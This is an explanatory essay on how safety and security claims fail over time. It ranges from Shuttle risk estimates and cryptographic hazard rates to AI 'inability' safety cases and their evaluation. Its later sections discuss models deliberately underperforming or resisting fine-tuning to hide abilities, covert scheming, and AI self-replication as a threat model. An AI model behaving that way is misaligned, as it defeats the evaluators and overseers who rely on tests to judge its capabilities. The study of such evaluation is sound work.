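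Independent failure is often a reasonable assumption for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but not for software. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one programmer mishandles an input, the next is more likely to mishandle it too.

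Ordinary testing can easily miss correlated failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails when two of them fail together. If the failures were independent, the system would fail at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 300 times higher. Even at that rate, a year of continuous testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

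Aviation regulators responded by exempting software errors from the numerical requirement. Manufacturers instead follow detailed rules for writing, reviewing and testing the code, with stricter rules for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini complained that this amounted to requiring a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. In 2011 they suggested using such evidence to estimate the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Careful development raises that probability, but it does not show that a program with faults will fail only once in a billion hours.

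### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

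Other rockets had already failed often enough to cast doubt on the claim. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and Feynman cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of such rockets, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 might be a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The managers could point to 24 successful flights before Challenger. By the rule of three, 24 successes are compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%, so the flights gave no way to tell whether the managers' figure, the engineers' figure or a much worse one was right. NASA also took warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly burned through the rubber seals in the booster joints. In one case the gas had eaten only a third of the way through, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three".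 Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

Columbia broke up in 2003, and NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, about one loss per 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned in 30 years to re-estimate the Shuttle's original risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), by Teri Hamlin and colleagues, puts the risk at roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights and about 1 in 90 on the last ones. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had identified the main dangers, and most of the improvement followed the two accidents.

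A risk of 1 in 10 would give only an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row. NASA may have been lucky, or the recalculated risk may be somewhat too high, since analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost can easily see those dangers. Either way, the managers were wrong by a factor of at least several hundred, and possibly ten thousand. They had treated 1 in 100,000 as a fact about the vehicle, although it was not based on any count of events.

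### When someone causes the event

The FAA's calculations cover gusts, lightning, bird strikes and baggage fires, but explicitly leave out sabotage and other intentional acts, because the probability of a chance failure doesn't measure how likely someone is to cause one deliberately. The three devices that each fail by chance once in a thousand hours have a 10⁻⁹ probability of all failing in the same hour. A saboteur who has read the wiring diagram can disable all three at once.

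Rare faults in software are even more useful to an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A maintenance engineer could sensibly leave such faults alone, but an attacker can search for them. If one input in a billion triggers a fault, a computer that tries 1,000 inputs a second will find such an input after about 12 days on average. The fault's rarity affects only the length of this search. Afterwards, the attacker can reuse the input on every machine that runs the program, and it will work nearly every time.

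A defender who faces an adversary therefore can't rely on the claim that an attack is rare. The defender can argue instead that finding the rare case costs too much, or that nobody knows how to find it, but needs evidence for that argument. The FAA took this approach to cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. It required doors that could withstand a forced entry, and it specified the force of the blows rather than the probability of a hijacking.

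Attackers can also use the defence itself. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced door worked as designed and kept the captain from getting back in.

### The dispute over terrorism risk models

Governments still have to decide which attacks to prepare for, and in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security tried to do this with the methods engineers use for accidents. Its bioterrorism assessment divided an attack into a sequence of steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and releasing it. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome at each step, and a computer combined the estimates to rank the threats.

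A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and objected that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events. Terrorists watch what the defender does and choose accordingly. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one pathogen, they may switch to another, so a probability estimated before the purchase no longer applies. The committee recommended models that represent terrorists as intelligent adversaries pursuing their own goals, and it advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected it.

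The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised a simpler formula the same year in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. Multiplying average values gives the wrong answer when the quantities depend on one another, and an attacker makes sure that they do. Suppose guards protect a building perfectly on half the days and not at all on the others. Its average vulnerability is 50%, but an attacker who watches the building will come only on an unguarded day and always get in.

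In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Cox argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker acts on different information. If each of ten possible attack plans has an independent 10% chance of being workable, a defender who studies each plan separately sees ten unlikely attacks. But there is a 65% chance that at least one plan works, and an attacker who can test them in advance will choose one that works.

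Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that a probability that terrorists will choose a certain weapon expresses what analysts know and don't know about the terrorists, and does not imply that terrorists choose at random. Analysts can ask experts for new estimates under each proposed defence, which allows for some of the switching that worried the committee. To build a game-theory model, the alternative, analysts need to know what the terrorists want, and they usually assume that terrorists pursue it efficiently, although real groups may be badly informed or attached to a familiar method. Ezell and colleagues concluded that no single method was likely to be enough and that several could complement one another.

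The defenders are right that probability still has meaning when the adversary is intelligent. Insurers predict the number of burglaries well, because there are many each year and most burglars behave much as they did the year before. A ranking based on expert judgement can also be better than no ranking when a government has to divide a budget. But insurers don't publish a list of houses that they consider too unlikely a target to need a lock. And when a kind of attack has hardly ever happened, there are too few past cases to support a similar prediction, so the critics' objection is strongest where the estimate is lowest. If a government leaves a route unguarded because experts think an attack there is improbable, it gives attackers a reason to use that route.

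## How each kind of claim fails over time

An estimate that an attack is improbable can go out of date as soon as a government acts on it. Claims that rest on proof, cost or a failed search also go out of date, at different speeds and for different reasons. This section compares them using S(t), the probability that a claim that stands on today's evidence will still stand in t years. The formulas below are textbook results or simple arithmetic. The calculations are original to this comparison and use either invented figures or published data.

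### A wrong premise

For an impossibility claim, let q be the chance that the derivation or one of its premises is wrong, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wrote as P(¬A). Let F(t) be the chance that someone discovers such an error within t years, if there is one. Then

S(t) = 1 − q × F(t).

Suppose q, the chance that the claim was wrong from the start, is 1%, and critics have a 10% chance each year of noticing an error if there is one. Over ten years, their chance of finding an existing error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so S(10), the chance that the claim is still unrefuted, is 99.35%. S(t) never falls below 99%, because critics can only find an error that was there from the start. If they find nothing in ten years, a user can lower the chance of a hidden error from 1% to about 0.35%, but if nobody was checking, it stays at 1%.

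The chance q stays fixed only while people use the system as the proof assumes. When Soviet suppliers printed some one-time pad pages twice, messages encrypted with those pages were no longer perfectly secret, although the mathematics had not changed.

### The date when a cost claim lapses

Let C be the cost of the best known attack, B the attacker's budget in the same units, and g the number of times a year that the attacker's reach doubles. The attacker can afford the attack after

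T = log₂(C/B) / g years.

S(t) is 1 until an attacker can afford the attack and 0 afterwards. If the attack costs 2²⁰ (about a million) times the attacker's current budget, and what the attacker can afford doubles every year, the claim lasts 20 years.

Suppose that in year 5 someone publishes an algorithm that is 2¹⁰ times better. The remaining 15 years shrink to 5, and the claim fails in year 10. If the algorithm appears in year 12 instead, when only 8 years of margin are left, the attack is within reach immediately. The same algorithm removes more years when hardware improves more slowly. If reach doubles only every two years, the original margin lasts 40 years, and the algorithm removes 20 of them.

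Forecasts of this kind can be quite good. SHA-1 is a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. People sign the fingerprint instead of the file, so someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a "collision") can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. MIT Technology Review (2012) reported a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel that a criminal organisation could easily afford to produce a collision by 2018 and an academic group by 2021. A team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced one in February 2017, and *History of Hash Function Attacks* (Wilcox, 2017) called SHA-1 "officially broken" the next day. Walker's prices may have been right, but Google had far more computing power than the groups he had in mind, so anyone who needed protection from an attacker of Google's size had to use an earlier date.

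Knowing when a "cannot" claim will fail helps only if people act on it. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) reports that in 1977 NIST's predecessor called the Data Encryption Standard, which has a 56-bit key, satisfactory for the next ten to fifteen years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

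The cost C can also be very uncertain. NIST's main new standard for key exchange, ML-KEM, comes from Kyber. Bernstein quotes the Kyber team's estimate that breaking the smallest version takes 2¹⁵¹ operations, which is 2⁸ times the 2¹⁴³ needed to find an AES-128 key. The team added that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction. With reach doubling every year, that error would move the lapse date by up to 16 years either way. Both figures are far beyond any attacker's means today, but a date calculated from them needs a wide range around it.

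### Hazard rates in NIST's competition

When a claim rests on a failed search, there is no margin to divide by a growth rate. The natural measure is the hazard rate h, the yearly chance of a break. If h is constant,

S(t) = e^(−ht).

The 69 schemes in NIST's post-quantum competition give an estimate of the rate h. Of these, 48 survived the 13-month first round, which gives −ln(48/69) / 1.08, or about 0.34 a year. After another 4.75 years, on 1 November 2023, 36 of those 48 were still unbroken, which gives −ln(36/48) / 4.75, or about 0.06 a year. If the rate had stayed at 0.34, only about ten would have survived.

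The early rate was also high in the AES competition. Bernstein notes that cryptanalysts publicly broke 5 of the 15 entries within 12 months, though he warns that this is a small and arbitrary selection.

Even the 6% is an average over a falling rate. Going by the dates of the papers Bernstein cites, ten of the twelve later breaks appeared by the end of 2020, and the other two, of Rainbow and SIKE, appeared in 2022. That is about 12% of the survivors a year up to the end of 2020 and about 2% a year afterwards. These figures are uncertain because the twelve breaks came from only seven lines of attack, and seven independent events would be compatible with an average anywhere from about 2% to 12% a year.

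Two reasons for the fall are reassuring. Each break removed a breakable scheme from the pool, so the share of sound schemes among the rest rose, and attackers tend to find the easiest flaws first. But cryptanalysts may also have lost interest in schemes that had dropped out of the competition, which would lower the rate even if the remaining schemes were no safer.

Whether h eventually reaches zero matters a lot over long periods. In a model by Daniel Brown, every cryptosystem is breakable, and the chance that someone has found the break approaches 100% as the search goes on. Bernstein objects that nobody can test this, because a broken scheme would confirm the model and too short a search could always explain an unbroken one. The opposite view, that some schemes will never be broken, is just as hard to test.

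A low hazard rate can still leave a substantial risk. Bernstein imagines 1,000 proposals, of which cryptanalysts break 100 in the first three years and another 10 in the next twelve years. Someone who picks at random among the 900 that survived the first three years has at least a 1.1% chance of choosing a breakable one. He asks why cryptographers worry about picking a weak key with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ but pay so little attention to this risk.

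### New searchers and new tools

A hazard rate per year is roughly the number of serious searches that year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, so the rate alone doesn't show how much searching was done. Expert time for these searches is scarce. For example, Bernstein quotes a European review that called the effort spent on the five AES finalists "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into its own cipher in the 1970s.

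AI systems have greatly reduced the effort that some of this searching takes. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that one attack on seven-round AES had held the record since 2013, and Claude Mythos Preview found an improvement to it in about a week. An estimate of h based on the thirteen years without an improvement would have been close to zero. Suppose that such tools triple the number of serious searches, each as likely to succeed as before. A hazard rate of 6% then becomes 18%, and the claim's chance of surviving ten years falls from 55% to 17%.

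That calculation is probably too pessimistic for well-studied designs and too optimistic for neglected ones. Anthropic reports gains of less than a factor of ten against SHA-1 and the cipher Salsa20, which experts have both studied for many years. A new tool should also run out of easy discoveries, as people did, and there will then be stronger evidence that any scheme that survives is secure. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, made this argument in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), saying that only attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models would make people trust it more.

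He was commenting on a result that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. The company's models had found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice standards for key exchange and signatures. The algorithm would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, according to the researchers NPR consulted, and the observable universe has far fewer atoms than that. It is also much slower than existing attacks at the key sizes used in practice, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It becomes faster only when keys are enormous.

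The claim that nobody can break ML-KEM still stands, but it is probably more likely to fail in any given year than it was before. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards use, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Cryptographic Incident Review Group, made up of nearly two dozen cryptographers, expects others to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether an improved attack will break the key sizes in use.

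### Rare events over many trials

For a rarity claim, what matters is the number of trials n. If each carries an independent chance p of the event, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and S is whatever remains. With p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand trials give a 0.1% chance of seeing the event. A million trials give 63%, and three million give 95%.

Time affects a low-frequency claim only because uses accumulate. A service that runs 100,000 times a year reaches its millionth run after ten years. If use doubles every year from the same start, it gets there during the fourth year, though the service is no less reliable. A claim that was reasonable for a small trial may therefore be unreasonable for the full launch.

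When the event happens, the estimate of p may still be correct, since it implies about one occurrence in a million trials. The mistake was to conclude that the event would not happen. The formula does not cover events that somebody causes on purpose.

With the example figures, the proof has a 99% chance of still standing after ten years and the same chance after 25. Between those two points, the chance falls from 100% to zero for the cost claim with a 20-year margin, from 55% to 22% for the scheme with a 6% hazard rate, and from 37% to 8% for the service with steady use. The order depends on the figures chosen, and a claim based on a failure rate of 10⁻¹² would hold for longer than most ciphers.

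### Warnings and past exposure

| Ground | How the claim fails | Warning | Does the failure reach back? | Review it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law or proof | Suddenly, when someone finds a wrong premise | Usually little | Yes, to every use the wrong premise affected | Independent checks of the premises, repeated when the use changes |
| Cost | Steadily as reach grows, with jumps when methods improve | Years for cheaper computing, little for a better method | The claim was true earlier, but recorded messages become readable | Recalculate the margin every year and after each better attack |
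| No known method | Suddenly | Sometimes, from attacks on weaker or related designs | Yes, the method would always have worked | New searches by different people and with each new tool |
| Rarity | With exposure, as trials add up | Near misses and growing use | Not if the estimated rate was right | Count events and trials, and recalculate before use grows |

The history of hash functions shows how hard it can be to interpret a warning. MD5 appeared in 1992, and some cryptanalysts soon predicted collisions. Twelve years passed without one, and developers came to treat MD5 and SHA-1 "as black boxes with magic properties" (Mironov, 2005). In August 2004 researchers announced breaks of MD5 and several related hash functions. NIST (2004) responded that the results did not cast doubt on SHA-1's security, since the attacks had broken only a weakened variant of it.

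Six months later Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced an attack on full SHA-1 that needed about 2⁶⁹ operations instead of the intended 2⁸⁰. Until then, the claim that SHA-1 was safe had rested mainly on nobody knowing a better method than blind search. After the announcement it rested on the attack being too expensive to run, with a much smaller safety margin, and Walker could estimate when the claim would stop being true. NIST's statement matched the evidence available in August, but a careful user would still have raised the hazard rate, since similar designs often share a weakness.

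Researchers also broke variants of SIKE before SIKE itself. From 2017 onwards, Christophe Petit and others published attacks on these variants, using the extra points that each party publishes in the key exchange. None of those attacks worked against SIKE, but they gave anyone following the literature reason to raise their estimate of its hazard rate. Cloudflare and Google tried SIKE in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised "a decade unscathed". The attack that eventually broke SIKE relied on a 1997 theorem from outside cryptography. Ernst Kani, who proved the theorem, said in Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* that his problem "had nothing to do with cryptography".

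A cryptographic scheme that researchers take decades to break "was never secure", as Bernstein puts it, so its users may have been exposed long before anyone announced a break. Users can also remain exposed after a public break. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010, six years after researchers announced the first ones. Analysts concluded that its makers had their own collision method, possibly older than the published one.

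### Arguments that mix several grounds

Most practical arguments need several premises of different kinds, and they fail as soon as the first premise does. Suppose a company wants an encrypted file to stay secret for ten years. There is a 99% chance that the security proof for its protocol has no relevant error. The key is so long that blind search is out of the question. Nobody knows a shortcut, with a hazard rate of 6%, and each month there is a one in a thousand chance that an employee leaks the key by accident. If these risks are independent, the chance that the file stays secret is

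0.99 × 1 × 0.55 × 0.89 = 0.48.

Doubling the key length leaves this at 48%, while choosing a scheme with a 2% hazard rate raises it to 72%. Reviewers therefore gain most by examining the weakest premise, though people often prefer to improve the one they can calculate.

AES has had this problem in practice. Its designers and NIST wrongly said that table lookups, a common way to program the cipher, were not vulnerable to timing attacks. The time a lookup takes can depend on the secret key, so an attacker who measures it can work the key out. Bernstein points out that these attacks succeed however many rounds the cipher has, so adding rounds to protect against better mathematics doesn't help when an assumption about timing is wrong.

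Every cost claim is mixed in this way. Suppose a claim has a 20-year margin, and each year there is a 6% chance that someone finds a method good enough to remove that margin. The chance that the claim lasts the full 20 years is e^(−1.2), or 30%. An engineer who quotes only the margin leaves out the 70% chance that the claim fails sooner.

Defenders can also combine premises so that a claim fails only when all of them have failed. A hybrid system encrypts with two schemes at once, so an attacker has to break both. If each has a 45% chance of failing within ten years and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that time is about 20%. The Cryptographic Incident Review Group recommends hybrids and says the schemes should have different mathematical foundations, because one published attack can break several similar schemes.

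### Taking one ground for another

NPR's report on the November result began by describing lattice encryption as "previously thought to be unbreakable by even quantum computers". Cryptographers had thought only that nobody knew how to break it. Daniele Micciancio, a member of the review group, put the general claim more carefully in Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*: people could solve the hard problems behind encryption, "but not without taking a very long amount of time". The article puts that time at many trillions of years for RSA-2048. Such estimates depend on the algorithm, though a reader can easily mistake them for laws of nature. Rivest estimated that factoring RSA-129 would take quadrillions of years, and it was factored 17 years later.

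After the attack on HAWK, ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* made the opposite mistake when it concluded that no algorithm, however carefully designed, can be considered permanently secure. This is sensible advice about ciphers with short keys, but it is false of the one-time pad, whose secrecy doesn't depend on an attack remaining undiscovered.

Specialists' documents can cause the same confusion more subtly. In June 2026 Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2026) picked out two statements about Kyber. One is that its security rests on the hardness of a problem about module lattices, a structured kind of lattice. This is based on a theorem that the documentation describes as "non-tight". The theorem turns any attack on Kyber into a method of solving the lattice problem, but that method may take enormously more work than the attack. A practical attack on Kyber could therefore exist even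 if the lattice problem is as hard as everyone believes. The word "theorem" suggests an impossibility claim, but users have only a no-known-method claim about the lattice problem, loosely connected to Kyber's security.

The other statement is that the best known attacks don't use the lattice's structure, so the designers analysed the problem as though it had none. The statement covered only known attacks, and the only reason to think the structure was harmless was that nobody had managed to exploit it. Anthropic's result, five months later, concerned module lattices, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The designers' analysis is still correct for keys of the size people use, because the older attacks remain the fastest. For much larger keys attacked by a quantum computer, it now appears to overestimate the security.

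## How AI inability arguments are built

A developer who claims that an AI model cannot cause a catastrophe also relies on several grounds at once. Clymer and colleagues compare such a model to a robber who cannot steal a diamond because he is an infant. The diamond is safe from him even if nobody has locked it away and even if he is dishonest.

A developer who claims that a model can't do something has to establish it with evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why older engineering methods don't carry over easily to AI. Engineers specify what an aircraft's control system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then discover what it can do. Most evidence for an inability argument therefore comes from failed attempts to get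 the model to do something.

### The six premises

Clymer and colleagues break the standard argument into six premises. The first is that a red team, a group that plays the attacker's role, has identified the ways users or the AI system could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. For example, a terrorist might ask the system for detailed instructions for a biological weapon.

The second premise is that the red team has designed proxy tasks that a system must be able to do to carry out those strategies. Letting a system try to develop a real weapon would be dangerous, so the proxy might be a set of questions about weapon development. The task has to be necessary for the harm, because otherwise a system could fail it and still do the harm. Such tasks are difficult to design. In another example, an AI system survives and multiplies on the internet by earning money, and the proxy task is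 to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. A system that can't open the account might still earn money some other way, or pay a person to open it.

Third, the system fails the tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it on them, usually by training it further on human demonstrations. Fourth, fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons why it might not. The system may be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated. The training may go wrong, or the demonstrations may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training to hide what it can do. They add that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning can be trusted to reveal a system's abilities.

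The fifth premise is that the system stays unable throughout the deployment window, even though it may learn from use and people may modify it. A system that can't help with a biological weapon at first might work out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

Finally, the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system at finding harmful strategies. No red team finds them all, so the developer can argue that better methods will add too little to matter, or promise to watch for such methods and reassess the system. That promise is only useful if the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) stay secure, since nobody can withdraw a stolen copy.

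Clymer and colleagues don't sort these premises by ground, but three of the six are no-known-method claims.

| Premise | Ground | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The red team has found the harmful strategies | No known method: the team can think of no others | A strategy that nobody listed |
| Every harmful strategy requires a proxy task | No known method: nobody knows a way around the task | A route to the harm that avoids the task |
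| The system fails the tasks after fine-tuning | Direct observation | A mistake in running or scoring the tests |
| Fine-tuning brings out the system's ability | No known method: nobody could get more out of it | A better prompt, tool or set of demonstrations |
| The system stays unable during deployment | A forecast, sometimes with a cost claim about modifying it | A skill gained through use or further training |
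| The red team keeps up with users | A forecast about other people's searches | A more skilled or more persistent user |

Together, the six amount to "we could not get the model to do it", plus a forecast that nobody else will manage it before the next assessment. None of them rests on a law of nature or a proof.

### From a risk model to a test score

In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, a lot of reasoning separates a test score from the conclusion that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template starts from that conclusion and replaces it, step by step, with narrower claims until it reaches one that a test result can support.

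The template's first step separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. A developer can't test a system on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline. The part of the template that covers novel attacks is not really an inability argument, since it depends on what the developer does.

For conventional attacks, the developer next chooses risk models. The developer can concentrate on the easiest ones, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. The template's example is a non-expert who attacks critical national infrastructure with the system's help. Its claim is that the system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

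The developer then turns "attack" into two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests whether the AI system can find vulnerabilities and the other whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges without the AI system. In the tests, the AI system may work alone, work under a person's supervision or assist a human participant. The branch ends in a result such as "in automated tests with human oversight, the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on finding vulnerabilities".

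Only this last claim rests directly on observation. Each step back up requires the further claim that the narrower statement is an adequate substitute for the broader one, and Goemans and colleagues list reasons to doubt several of these claims. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks that the system does badly. Separate scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities may miss what the system can do by combining the two. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A state may also have better training data than the evaluator, such as a private database of vulnerabilities.

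The template assumes three claims without evidence. One, that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, is true by definition. The other two, which could be false, are that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that testers can underestimate the system only by doing too little or because the system deliberately underperforms. Choosing the easiest risk models also assumes that tasks are easy or hard for an AI system in roughly the same order as for people. That is doubtful because a model has read far more than any person but may fail at tasks an apprentice finds simple.

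### Whether failed tests can show inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set lower bounds on an AI system's abilities but never upper ones, so no amount of testing can show that a system is unable to do a task. A success proves that the system can do the task, but a failure shows only that one way of asking didn't work, and nobody has a principled method for telling whether a better way exists.

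For example, on a computer security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and feeds the results back to it. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations closes only part of this gap, because people can't demonstrate a kind of attack that no human has discovered. A system may also pick up a missing skill while working on a task, so failing every component of a dangerous activity doesn't guarantee that it would fail at the whole.

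Bayes' rule, applied to failed searches as before, suggests that "never" is a little too strong. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a model lacks some skill, and testers then try and fail to bring it out. If the testers had a 90% chance of succeeding with a model that has the skill, the developer can now be 98% sure that this model lacks it. If they had a 50% chance, the developer can be 89% sure. Failure is evidence in both cases, but the objection still has force because nobody knows which chance to use, and a single change of scaffolding turned 5% into 71%.

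Barnett and Thiergart also concede that when the worry is misuse by people, testers only need to find more of the model's abilities than attackers will, not all of them. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training and fine-tuning it for the dangerous task. This could work against amateurs if the weights remain secret, though not necessarily against a state with its own experts. When the worry is an AI system acting on its own, testers have to compete with the system itself, which may be better at using its abilities than they are at finding them.

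The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and helped write the cyber template, is more favourable to inability arguments. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says people implicitly make this kind of argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. AISI thinks the argument is good for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Small errors start to matter near the threshold: the tests may not match real attacks, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the system may be deliberately underperforming.

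When a system is far from the threshold, all of these errors together may not change the answer. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, as a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It is very hard to imagine scaffolding that would let GPT-2 attack a power grid. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring the margin by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, much as cryptographers attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds. They rate the argument's potential strength as "strong" but its scalability as "weak", because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

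AISI's position seems right for systems like GPT-2, but it requires a reliable way to measure distance from the threshold. Cryptographers can compare the number of operations an attack requires with the number an attacker can perform. No common unit exists for comparing a score on capture-the-flag challenges with the capability needed to attack a real power grid. If a developer had set the threshold at 50% on CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo's 5% would have looked like a tenfold margin, and the new scaffolding would have removed that margin.

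By 2026, people who ran AI tests commonly saw the results as lower bounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most assessments underestimate the harm a model could do, because the worst behaviour they find is typically only a lower bound. In December 2026, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built as its hardest test. AISI described the results as minimum capabilities, not upper limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

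Even a success sets a lower bound on ability only under the test's conditions. The simulated network had no security staff to respond to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, though they acknowledge that developers' confidence would vary. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assign probabilities to the template's branch on novel attacks. This branch requires the developer to detect any new kind of attack within one day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within one more day.

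That fragment has seven components, and all of them must hold. If they are independent and each has probability p, the fragment holds with probability p⁷. For 95% confidence in the fragment,

p⁷ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.993.

Each component therefore needs a probability of about 99.3%. A more cautious method, which adds up each component's chance of being wrong and doesn't assume independence, gives nearly the same answer. With lower illustrative values, between 60% and 90% for the three main claims, multiplication gives about 20% confidence in the fragment, and the cautious method gives a lower bound of zero.

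By the same arithmetic, 90% confidence in each of Clymer and colleagues' six premises gives 0.9⁶, or 53%, confidence in the whole argument. Reaching 95% overall requires about 99.1% in each, which seems hard to justify for the premise that a red team will keep up with every user for a year.

Barrett and colleagues point out that multiplying the probabilities of the premises penalises thoroughness, since every extra premise a careful author writes down lowers the result. Multiplying may also give too low a figure because the premises are not independent. A skilled red team, for example, makes several of them more likely at once. The result is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the system is safe. As with the physics arguments that Ord and colleagues examined, a flaw in a safety argument doesn't usually mean that a disaster will follow.

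Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely the doubts in the cyber template were to prove justified, using a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played an expert, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The panel put seven of the eight doubts between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the doubt that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs agreed to within a few percentage points, and in an earlier trial on 100 forecasting questions the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters. But copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts.

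### An outside review of a real inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

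An advantage of this structure is that the conclusion holds if either inability claim is true. If each claim had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be only 4%. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that both rest on the same proxy-test method. If that method tends to miss abilities, both claims could be wrong.

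*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes a review by six outsiders that took about four person-months. The reviewers found moderate support in the tests for the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks the tested abilities in actual use. They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but were unsure whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or only as research.

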